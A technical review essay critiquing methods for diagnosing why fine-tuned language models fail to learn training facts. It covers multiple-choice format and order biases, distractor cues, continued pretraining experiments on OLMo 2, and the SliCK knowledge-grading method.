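The cut-off of 0.3 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence involves no sampling error if the tester reads the probabilities directly, but the choice of logarithm can still decide the result, as one of the invented Toledo cases showed. To see the full arithmetic, suppose that fine-tuning moves the probabilities of four options from (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.05). The average of the two is (0.525, 0.375, 0.05, 0.05). The last two options contribute nothing, because the models agree on them. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

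½ [0.85 ln(0.85/0.525) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.375)] + ½ [0.20 ln(0.20/0.525) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.375)] = ½ (0.309) + ½ (0.244) = 0.28.

Dividing this divergence by ln 2 converts it to bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms, and gives 0.40, which is above the cut-off. Since 0.3 bits equals 0.21 in natural units, the label of every item between 0.21 and 0.30 in natural units depends on which unit is used. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.53 here with natural logarithms, and a cut-off of 0.3 on that scale would include far smaller shifts. Using either bits or square roots would put more items in the category of conflict with the base model. Without knowing the unit, a reader can't reproduce the 13.2 percent share that Xue and colleagues give for that category.

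### Letters and completions

Extra samples can't correct an error caused by the question's format, because the format affects every draw in the same way. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two multiple-choice methods, picking a letter and scoring each option as a completion, in 22 models, 11 of which were base models. The table gives the percent correct for two of the base models on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a short everyday scene. Guessing would score 25 percent on both tests.

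| Base model and test | Letters, no examples | Completion, no examples | Letters, 5 examples | Completion, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 65 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25 | 78 | 56 | 79 |
| Mistral Small 24B, MMLU | 78 | 47 | 81 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B, HellaSwag | 25 | 81 | 82 | 83 |

Mistral Small scored at chance on HellaSwag when it had to answer with a letter, but with the same parameters it gave the right ending the highest score 81 percent of the time. With five worked examples, the gap almost disappeared. A zero-shot probe with letters would have given P_exist = 0 for most of these items, wrongly indicating missing knowledge when the problem was the format.

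The completion method does worse on MMLU. Many exam questions ask "Which of the following...", which makes little sense when the prompt doesn't list the options. The zero-shot completion prompts that Lee and colleagues used also contain only the question, without the word "Answer:" to show what should come next. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, a single worked example raised Llama 3.1 8B's completion score from 46 to 66 percent. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, scores base models by completion but warns that the format can be difficult for them without examples.

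Both formats can therefore miss knowledge the model has, so a low score in one is weak evidence of missing knowledge until the tester has tried the other. Worked examples usually help, but not always. When Lee and colleagues added five examples to a test of easy science questions answered by letter, the score of the smallest Llama base model, which has one billion parameters, fell from 67 to 46 percent.

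It is also hard to tell by looking at a question which format will suit it. Lee and colleagues labeled a sample of questions by grammatical form, assigning a question to completion if an option could finish it as a sentence, and trained a classifier on the labels. On MMLU, choosing the format this way lowered the score of all 22 models, by 8 points on average, compared with using the better format throughout. A classifier trained on the models' own results did much better on HellaSwag, but its input includes the position of the correct answer, which may explain some of the gain. For example, if a model always answers A, the classifier can choose the letter format whenever A is correct.

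These results matter for how Xue and colleagues convert training items. In their example about deep learning, all four options begin with "is a", so they are sentence endings listed under letters, which looks more like HellaSwag than MMLU. If many of their converted items have this form, a zero-shot probe would probably miss facts that the base model could have supplied by finishing the sentence. For the Toledo item, a tester could put "The capital of Toledo District is" before each town and compare the probabilities, which is closer to how the fact would have appeared in pretraining.

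### The order of the options

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that in completion scoring the prompt doesn't include the other options, so their order cannot affect the result. Order can matter when the model answers with a letter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model gives Punta Gorda a weight of 0.5, Belmopan 0.3 and each of the other two towns 0.1, and that it gives the letter A twice the weight of any other letter. If the two weights multiply, Punta Gorda has a probability of 0.67 when it is option A. If Belmopan is A and Punta Gorda is B, Punta Gorda falls to 0.38 and Belmopan becomes the most probable answer at 0.46.

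*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured such effects in 41 base and fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options so that every option appeared once under every letter. More accurate models changed their answers on fewer questions. Within each model, answers changed most often when the two leading options had similar probabilities. Order therefore matters most for half-known facts, which are already a problem for the cut-offs. On a four-option question, a model that changes its answer is wrong in at least one rotation, so it scores at most 0.75 and fails the 0.8 test.

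In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question under the same letter, repeated this for each of the four letters, and compared the results. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy differed between the best and worst letter by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B. With five examples, the gap for the smaller model grew to 56.9 points. They suggest that worked examples can add their own bias when their correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters. The models were served through commercial interfaces and were probably not base models, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large the bias would be in a probe.

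The direction of the error depends on whether the tester reshuffles the options between samples. With a fixed order, a model that always answers A passes the 0.8 test on every item whose correct option is A. If the correct options are evenly spread across the four letters, that is a quarter of all items, far more than would pass if the model guessed afresh each time. The tester would conclude that the base model knows many facts it doesn't. On the other three quarters, always answering A could hide facts it does know. Reshuffling reduces the first error, because a model that always answers A scores about 0.25. Calderon and colleagues shuffle the options so that the correct one appears under each letter exactly twice in eight answers.

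Xue and colleagues record the position of the correct option but don't describe changing it between samples. If the order of the options was fixed, a preference for one letter would produce the same wrong answer in every sampling run. Some of the stable errors among their unlearned items could therefore come from this preference rather than from missing knowledge.

An answer that stays the same when the options are reordered can still be wrong. A common way to reduce order effects is to ask the question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities, and choose the option with the highest product. Ok and colleagues found that this cut the number of questions with changing answers by about a third, but part of that reduction came from choosing the same wrong option each time.

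### Distractors that give the answer away

Poor distractors bias the probe's score upward. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that doesn't see the question can pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. For the Toledo item, the distractors Belmopan, Guatemala City and San Salvador would have a similar effect, because Punta Gorda would be the only option that isn't a national capital.

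The correct option can also stand out when it and the distractors come from different sources. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reports that HellaSwag has the highest known accuracy from the options alone, and attributes this to its mix of human-written answers and model-written distractors. The conversion by Xue and colleagues carries the same risk, since they keep the original training answer and write the other options afterward. Length could give the answer away, as in their deep learning example, where the correct option has nine words and the distractors have four or five. *Shared Imagination* (2024) reports the same pattern in one type of model-written question. For most of the models that wrote these questions, the correct option was the longest of the four more than half the time.

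Repeated sampling does not solve this problem, because a model that relies on a cue will choose the same option every time. If the cue points to the right option, the model scores five out of five without knowing the fact, and the developer wrongly concludes from P_exist = 1 that the fault lies in training. The cue can also hide unlearned items. A fine-tuned model that never learned the fact may still pick the right option, so the item is never diagnosed.

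The simplest check is to give the base model the options without the question. If it still prefers Punta Gorda, the tester needs new distractors. *BenchMarker* uses a more selective version, in which three models vote on the answer from the options alone and also guess the missing question. An item counts as flawed only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. This keeps items where the models worked out the question, but a probe for a single fact should probably exclude those too, since a model can work out the question without knowing the fact.

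Distractors that hint at the right answer probably don't offset the difficulty of the lettered format. HellaSwag's options contain the strongest known cues, yet both base models in the table above scored at chance on it with letters and no examples. A cue helps only a model that can already handle the format. Even if the two errors canceled in the total, they would fall on different items, so the estimated share of missing knowledge could be about right while many individual diagnoses were wrong.

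## Repairing the diagnosed gap by continued pretraining

If a base model lacks a fact, training it on text about that fact before fine-tuning should help, but fine-tuning for longer should not. Xue and colleagues tested both predictions. If the added text helped only where the zero-shot probe had found a gap, that would be good independent support for the probe, which is error-prone on single items.

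### The added text

The repair starts from the blind facts, which the base model almost never gets right in repeated answers. For each unknown entity, Xue and colleagues retrieved about 20 documents through WikiData (a public database of facts), Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model. The documents cover definitions, relations to other things and typical usage. The researchers mixed them with general text, such as web pages from OpenWebText and books from BookCorpus, in a ratio of 20 to 80 to keep the model from losing what it already knows. They say this ratio worked well in experiments, but they don't report results for other ratios or the total amount of text. After training the base model on the mixture, they fine-tuned it on the original items again.

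Xue and colleagues excluded "direct content" from the unlearned items when choosing the new documents, and favored background and explanation. Otherwise the repair would have been little more than extra training on the same sentences. But this rule is ambiguous. If it excluded only the wording of the Toledo item, an encyclopedia article about the district could still name Punta Gorda as the capital, and the model could learn the fact from it. If it excluded the fact itself, the model would read about the district's towns and people but still have to learn the capital during fine-tuning. Success would then show that background makes a new fact easier to learn, not that the text supplied the fact. They also don't mention checking the retrieved pages for copies of the benchmark questions, many of which are online.

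### More text or more epochs

The comparison covers four specialist datasets. The table shows the percentage of items learned under each treatment and the accuracy gain, in points, over two epochs of fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Learned, 2 epochs | Learned, 10 epochs | Learned, continued pretraining first | Accuracy gain, 10 epochs | Accuracy gain, continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 65.3 | 66.8 | 82.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
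| LegalBench (law) | 62.5 | 63.8 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| TechFAQ (technology) | 68.1 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 63.8 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Eight more epochs of fine-tuning barely changed the result on any dataset, while continued pretraining raised the share learned by 15.5 to 18 points. Xue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone can't fill the gaps and that the missing knowledge has to come from pretraining.

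It is not entirely clear what "learned" means here. The paper does not define the column heading, "learn rate", and its discussion describes the figure as coverage of the base model's blind spots. But blind facts come from items that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, so their coverage after ordinary fine-tuning should be near zero, not the 62 to 68 percent shown in the table. The figure is more likely the share of all training items that the model learned. Even then, about a third of the items would not have been learned after two epochs, more than double the 15.3 percent average given elsewhere in the paper. These four datasets may be harder, or the table may use a stricter standard for "learned".

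If the figure is a share of all items, it conflicts with the diagnosis in another way. On MedQA, 34.7 percent of items were unlearned after two epochs, and continued pretraining reduced this by 16.8 points, or 48 percent of the unlearned items. The same calculation gives 48 percent for LegalBench and 49 percent for the other two. Yet only 18.7 percent of unlearned items were diagnosed as missing knowledge. Conflicts with the base model, which get the same treatment, account for another 13.2 percent, for a total of 31.9 percent. The added text therefore seems to have fixed many items that were diagnosed as training faults. Missing knowledge may account for a larger share of unlearned items in specialist datasets than on average, but the paper doesn't break the causes down by dataset, so readers can't check.

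The main text reports gains of 9.4 to 14.1 percent, which are larger than those in the table. For MedQA, the text gives 12.5 percent and the table gives 8.3. Averaging over models can't explain the difference, because every gain in the table is smaller than the smallest one in the text. The two may use different measures for some datasets, but both report accuracy for MedQA. The MedQA figures would agree if 12.5 percent were a relative gain on a baseline of about 66 percent, but Xue and colleagues use the same notation for percentage points a few lines later. Both the text and the table show gains, but the size of those gains is uncertain by about half.

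Ten epochs is also a weak test of whether fine-tuning can teach the missing facts, because in the 50-epoch runs of Gekhman and colleagues, the model eventually learned even its unfamiliar items. The two treatments may also differ in variety of wording, as well as in the stage of training. Ten epochs show the model the same sentence about Toledo ten times, whereas 20 documents may describe the district in 20 different ways.

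Presenting the same facts in varied ways can help even when the amount of text stays the same. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the cutoff date of OLMo 2's training data. In one experiment, they pretrained the 7B model for 100 more steps and inserted text about these documents at every step. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts was 34.3 percent before this training. It rose to 37.2 percent when the inserted text repeated the original documents, and to 42.3 percent when the same amount of text retold them as textbook chapters, blog posts and answers to readers' questions. But repeating the originals raised the probability of the exact missing words in fill-in sentences more than retelling them did, so the advantage of variety depends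 partly on the test.

Xue and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by putting the variety into the fine-tuning data, for example by writing 20 differently worded items about each missing fact. If that had worked as well as continued pretraining, the original problem would have been that the training items were too few and too similar, and a developer could have fixed it without a second round of pretraining.

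### Remedies for the other causes

The other remedies improved accuracy less. Xue and colleagues tested them on Qwen and LLaMA models, in two sizes each. Separating contradictory training items and removing the wrong ones raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points, from 82.3 to 85.1 percent for Qwen-7B. Removal alone added about 1.5 points and separation alone about 2.2, so most of the benefit came from keeping valid but conflicting items apart.

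Shuffling the data and giving extra weight to subsets whose scores had fallen added 1.2 to 1.5 points on average, and more on the items most exposed to overwriting. In a summarization task, the score on the first tenth of the data rose from 0.41 to 0.53 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference summary's wording a model reproduces in order. The score on the last tenth fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.60. This is probably the most convincing of the repairs, because most of the gain appears where the theory predicts.

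On datasets chosen to show too little training, adding epochs until the held-out loss began to rise improved scores by 1.8 or 1.9 points. On the four specialist datasets, extra epochs had improved scores by 1.0 to 1.4 points, which Xue and colleagues call marginal. The successful gains are less than one point larger than the marginal ones, and they were measured on different datasets. Extra epochs are also the only remedy Xue and colleagues tried on a cause it was not meant for. They didn't test whether shuffling helps with missing knowledge, or whether 20 documents about Toledo help when the fault is a contradictory item. Without such tests, a gain from a remedy is only weak evidence that the problem came from the cause the remedy was designed to treat.

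Continued pretraining can also be used to correct confident wrong beliefs in the base model. After continued pretraining on verified text about the disputed facts, accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The share of training items on which the base model strongly preferred a wrong answer also fell, for example from 12.3 to 8.8 percent for Qwen-7B on ARC science questions. Across all models and benchmarks, continued pretraining removed about a quarter of these wrong preferences.

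When continued pretraining corrects a wrong answer, the correction doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose a model correctly names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District after training on documents about Belize. Before that training, the model may have had no link between the two names, or it may have had a strong bias toward "Belmopan" that the documents overcame. It may also have encoded the right answer in a form that the probe's prompt did not elicit, and the documents made that answer easier to produce.

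### Searching OLMo 2's training text

As a second check for missing knowledge, Xue and colleagues searched OLMo 2's open pretraining text. They found no match for 19.3 percent of the training items they examined and a contradiction for 14.5 percent. Missing facts were least common among reasoning items, at 13.1 percent.

The search covered only a small part of the text. For each dataset, the researchers used keywords for its main themes to retrieve 100,000 passages from OLMo 2's pretraining data, which contain about 3.1 billion documents. For a geography dataset, the keywords might bring up 100,000 passages about capitals and districts but none about Toledo. The researchers would then count a fact about Toledo as missing even if a hundred other documents stated it.

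It is also uncertain which collection they searched. They call it Dolma and give its size as 5 trillion tokens. The report on the model, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), gives the size of the pretraining data as 3.9 trillion tokens, of which more than 95 percent were web pages from another collection, DCLM, and less than 3 percent came from Dolma. The two collections probably overlap, since both draw on the Common Crawl web archive, but a search of Dolma alone would miss much of the pretraining data. The 7B model then went through midtraining on a further mix, whose source pool included 17 billion tokens of instruction data, along with academic papers and Wikipedia. A fact missing from the first stage could have been introduced during midtraining.

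A fact's presence in the text doesn't guarantee that the model learned it, either. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the data strongly predicts whether OLMo models recall it. The search by Xue and colleagues would count a single sentence about Toledo as a match, but a model might learn almost nothing from that sentence. Yet in an experiment in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for linking a model's knowledge to its pretraining data, frequency alone did not determine which facts a 1B model learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also have mattered.

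Xue and colleagues considered a full comparison infeasible at this scale. That is probably true for matches in meaning, but exact wording is much easier to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds every stretch of a model's answer that occurs word for word in OLMo 2's complete training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because it searches an index of the text that was sorted in advance. A tester could use the same index to count documents that contain "capital of Toledo District". The count would miss a sentence such as "Punta Gorda, where the district government sits", so a count of zero would not prove that the fact was absent from the data. A high count would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the fact, though Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document need not have caused the model's answer.

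Lee and colleagues had much firmer evidence that their new documents were absent from the model's training data. They searched the OLMo 2 index for each title and ten sentences from each document and found no matches. The publication dates are stronger evidence, because a model can't have been trained on a court opinion that did not yet exist. Testers can rarely use this argument for ordinary training items, because most concern facts that were on the web long before the model was trained.

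### Losses on general benchmarks

After the search, Xue and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2 7B on text chosen to fill the gaps and resolve the contradictions. Its scores fell on all six general benchmarks they report. The second and third columns give the percentage of related training items whose facts the search did not find or found contradicted.

| Benchmark | Not found | Contradicted | Change in score (%) |
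|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.7 | 8.3 | −3.5 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 15.2 | 6.8 | −2.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 9.4 | 4.1 | −1.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.5 | 11.6 | −6.8 |
| Natural Questions (web queries) | 18.3 | 9.7 | −4.3 |
| MMLU-Multi (several languages) | 23.1 | 15.4 | −8.1 |

The table shows the largest losses in the domains where the search found the most gaps, which is nearly the reverse of what the main text reports. According to the main text, continued pretraining significantly improved OLMo 2 in those domains, and careful balancing of the text limits any harm. The rates of missing facts also don't match the earlier search results. For example, the search gave 18.6 percent for general ability, but both exam benchmarks listed under that heading have lower rates.

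Xue and colleagues attribute the losses to "significant cognitive effort and internal recalibration" as the model takes in new and conflicting information. On this account, the disruption may be temporary and further fine-tuning could restore the general abilities, but they did not continue the training to see whether the scores recovered.

A more ordinary explanation is that further training on a finished model tends to damage it. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), on a medical language model, reports difficulty improving specialist skills in well-trained base models without losing general ability. The problem was worst in models that had gone through annealing, a final stage of training in which parameter updates shrink toward zero. OLMo 2 had just been through such a stage, on selected high-quality text. Restarting its training on a mixture with 80 percent general text like OpenWebText and BookCorpus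 could have undone some of the benefit, whatever facts the other 20 percent contained. Training on the general text alone would have tested this.

For the OLMo 2 experiment, Xue and colleagues also don't report the result that matters most for the diagnosis, which is how many training items the model learned after continued pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with fine-tuning alone. They give examples instead. When asked who the current US president is, the model more often gave the name in the fine-tuning data and less often the outdated one. When asked about the best route to a theory of quantum gravity, it moved toward loop quantum gravity, which the fine-tuning data favored over string theory. These examples suggest that the added text can change particular answers, but the second question has no agreed answer that the model could have been missing.

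### The missing control

In the four-dataset comparison, retrieving documents about the facts a model gets wrong and training on them first helped far more than eight extra epochs. That result is useful to developers, but it is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because Xue and colleagues never trained the model on the same kind of text about facts it already knew. If 20 documents about a known fact had helped just as much, the gain would have come from extra text in general, and the zero-shot probe would have identified nothing special about the blind facts.

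Continued pretraining may raise scores even when the added text has little to do with the tested subject. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained a 7B Qwen model further on German medical text and, for comparison, on the same amount of random German web text, less than 1 percent of which was medical. On a German version of MedQA, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 52.6 percent with medical text and to 53.2 percent with random text, and the difference between the two results was well within the margin of error. Averaged over four medical tests, the score rose from 59.1 to 64.9 percent with medical text and to 61.7 percent with random text, so random text produced almost half the gain that medical text did. The model was already instruction-tuned, and some of the improvement presumably came from practice in German, so the proportion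 may not carry over to English base models. But the study shows that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of new facts from other sources of improvement.

The amount of text needs a control too. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 2 base models on new papers and court opinions, with or without background reading. Background textbooks increased the gain in the log-probability of correct facts from 4.2 to 6.7, but using the same number of tokens for more copies and paraphrases of the documents themselves increased it to 7.3. The improvement from the textbooks is therefore not strong evidence that the models had lacked the background. For questions that required an inference, the two uses of the extra tokens were about equally good. Xue and colleagues compared only added text with no added text.

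Results from earlier medical models are another reason for caution. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. Nearly all the medical models failed to improve consistently on the general ones, even after both were fine-tuned on the task. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7 percent of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7 percent. Xue and colleagues' method may do better because it targets the facts a model gets wrong, but Jeong's findings make their uniformly positive results on four datasets harder to accept without a control.

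A failed repair would also be ambiguous. Even with the best training text, Lee and colleagues' 7B model answered only 42.3 percent of the factual questions about documents it had certainly never seen before the experiment. So if training on new documents about Belize doesn't help, the model may still have lacked the fact beforehand and failed to learn it from them.

A single training run could provide most of the missing evidence. The tester would divide the unlearned items into those whose facts the base model reliably knew and those whose facts were blind, then retrieve documents for a randomly chosen half of each group. All items would go through the same continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so any general benefit of extra text would reach both halves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that documents raise the share learned from 30 to 70 percent among blind items and from 50 to 60 percent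 among known ones. The gain specific to missing knowledge would be (70 − 30) − (60 − 50) = 30 points. If the two gains were equal, the documents would still help, but the probe would not identify which items need them.

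## Sorting facts by repeated few-shot questioning

Gekhman and colleagues needed a more careful test than one zero-shot prompt because their study depended on knowing which training items were new to the model. In their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the tester asks the base model each question many times, using ten different prompts, and sorts the fact into one of four grades. SliCK appeared two years before the incomplete-learning study, and several groups have since applied it to newer models.

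### From 170 answers to four grades

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from facts in the public database Wikidata. Each prompt includes four solved examples of the same kind, so the Toledo question follows four other questions about capitals. The examples show the base model what sort of answer to give, but the choice of examples can change the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues drew ten random sets. For each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

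Their measure, P_Correct(q, a; M, T), is the fraction of model M's answers to question q at temperature T that match the reference answer a. It is calculated over the ten greedy answers at T = 0 and the 160 sampled answers at T = 0.5. The grades depend only on whether each fraction is zero, one or in between. The last column of the table is an inference about how the zero-shot probe of Xue and colleagues would treat each grade.

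| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share | Zero-shot probe with a 0.8 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% | Passes if the model can handle the bare prompt and strongly prefers the answer |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% | Usually fails |
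| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% | Almost always fails |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% | Fails, unless the model can pick the answer from a list |

Gekhman and colleagues call the top three grades "Known". The shares are those they state for the dataset, though their counts for the training questions give 24, 25, 17 and 34 percent. The mix of grades varies greatly with the kind of fact. For PaLM 2-S, 61 percent of capitals were in the top grade and 8 percent in the bottom one, compared with 5 and 53 percent of people's birthplaces.

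A fact can be HighlyKnown and still fail the zero-shot probe, because that grade requires only that the correct answer rank first under every prompt. If the correct answer, Punta Gorda, had a probability of 0.6 and Belmopan 0.4 every time, all ten greedy answers would be correct, but only about six in ten answers sampled at T = 1 would be. Even if the probe passed every HighlyKnown fact and no others, it would give P_exist = 0 to 76 percent of this dataset, and fewer than half of those facts would be Unknown. PaLM 2-S could produce the rest under some prompt or in some sample.

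The stricter test for blind knowledge, which allows at most one correct answer in ten, would come closer to the Unknown grade. It would still include many WeaklyKnown facts, whose right answer appears only occasionally. After ten wrong answers, the true rate of correct answers could still be as high as 26 percent. After 170 wrong answers, the limit would be near 2 percent if the answers were independent, but it is somewhat higher because answers that share a prompt aren't fully independent.

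### Unfamiliar facts are learned late and at a cost

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions each, varied the proportion of Unknown items from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact but shared no subjects or answers with the training questions. Because fine-tuning could not teach the model the test answers, a lower test score meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

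Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model answered most of the Known training items correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it gradually learned the Unknown items, accuracy on the development set fell.

Scores might fall as Unknown items increase simply because a training set of fixed size then has fewer useful items. To check this, the researchers deleted the Unknown items and trained on the rest. At the best epoch the deletion made almost no difference, so the Unknown items had been harmless up to that point. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them did clearly better, and the gap grew with the number of items deleted.

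Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a linear model to the results from every epoch of every run:

Accuracy = β₀ + β_kn · N_kn/|D| + β_unk · N_unk/|D|,

where |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown items that the model has fitted so far. They also estimated it for seven kinds of fact that the training data left out.

| Test questions | β₀ | β_kn | β_unk | R² |
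|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of fact as in training | 36.9 | 7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| Kinds of fact absent from training | 36.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the linear model accounts for. Fitting an Unknown item lowers accuracy by about as much as fitting a Known item raises it. If a training set is half Known and half Unknown, and the model has already fitted the Known half, fitting the other half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The actual score on that set fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at the best epoch to 38.8 after 50 epochs, although the formula puts both scores about 2.4 points too low. The number of fitted Unknown items rises with training time, but the coefficient is unlikely to reflect harm from long training itself, because the runs without Unknown items lost very little accuracy between the best epoch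 and the last.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown items with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 59 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with longer training. It answered about 36 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for the ordinary model, but it gave far fewer wrong answers. For a developer whose items are beyond the base model, and who wants to avoid errors rather than teach those facts, this is cheaper than a second round of pretraining.

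### Half-known facts make the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether training only on HighlyKnown facts is safest, since it would avoid any harm from Unknown items. They trained on one grade at a time, again with 6,142 items, and compared the results with those from a set that kept the natural mix of grades. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the best epoch before the slash and epoch 50 after it.

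| Training items | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 / 41.8 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 |

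Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown items gave the best result, raising accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts by almost ten points over HighlyKnown items without meaningfully lowering accuracy on other categories. Because the test facts were not in the training data, the gain must come from the model getting better at producing facts it already partly knew. The natural mix did nearly as well at the best epoch, so a training set need not consist only of MaybeKnown items, but it should contain some.

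Acting on a strict cut-off alone is therefore risky. A developer who deleted every item with P_exist = 0 would remove most of the MaybeKnown items along with the Unknown ones, leaving something close to the HighlyKnown set, which scored three points lower.

Fine-tuning on Unknown items, the bottom grade, did the most damage. After 50 epochs, the model could recall only 55.8 percent of the facts it had answered correctly under all ten prompts before fine-tuning.

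### How good are the labels?

The grades can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of what a model really knows. Gekhman and colleagues checked them indirectly, reasoning that if a test fact is truly unknown, a model fine-tuned on other facts should still get it wrong. Accuracy on the Unknown test questions was at most 3.2 percent for every model in the table above, and the researchers conclude that no more than about 3 percent of the Unknown labels are mistaken.

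That estimate covers only the mistakes this check can expose. A fact the model stores but never produces in answer to a short question would fail both before and after fine-tuning. So would a fact with an awkward reference answer, since both steps require an exact match. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. Questions can also be ambiguous. Their own example of an Unknown fact is the location of Benedict, but several American towns have that name, and the question doesn't specify the one in Hubbard County.

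With fewer than ten prompts, the labels were less accurate, and the "Unknown" group contained more facts that the fine-tuned model could answer. A zero-shot probe uses one wording and no examples, so its "missing" group probably contains even more such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with a quicker method called P(True). The tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France", and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true", and facts that score below a threshold count as unknown. When both methods labeled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer far more of the ones labeled by P(True). The researchers call this comparison preliminary. Their printed P(True) prompt has no solved examples and asks for a letter, and this combination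 can reduce a capable base model's accuracy to chance. The poor result may therefore be partly due to the format, rather than the model failing to recognize the right answer.

### Newer models

The original experiments used a single model, which Gekhman and colleagues list as a limitation. The closest replication is by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted EntityQuestions facts for three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 prompts with three examples each. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown items and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts.

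The smallest model went through the same two stages as PaLM 2-S. In the first one or two epochs, it learned the question format and reached 93 percent on the test facts. It then learned about 95 percent of the Unknown items, while accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 points. Without the Unknown items, accuracy stayed near 96 percent. The two larger models ended at 85 or 86 percent with Unknown items and at 95 to 97 percent without them.

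In the larger models, accuracy on half-known (MaybeKnown) facts that were not in the training data fell by 18 or 19 points, compared with 11 or 12 points for HighlyKnown ones. This can mislead a tester diagnosing unlearned items. If fine-tuning damages a fact that the base model half knew, the zero-shot probe gives P_exist = 0, and the tester blames missing knowledge for a failed update.

Fine-tuning a model only on facts it knows well can lower its accuracy on facts it barely knows. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was about 15 to 17 percent before fine-tuning. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut it to 4 or 5 percent, whereas a mixture that included Unknown items left it at about 14 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts teaches the model a way of retrieving facts that doesn't work for hard ones.

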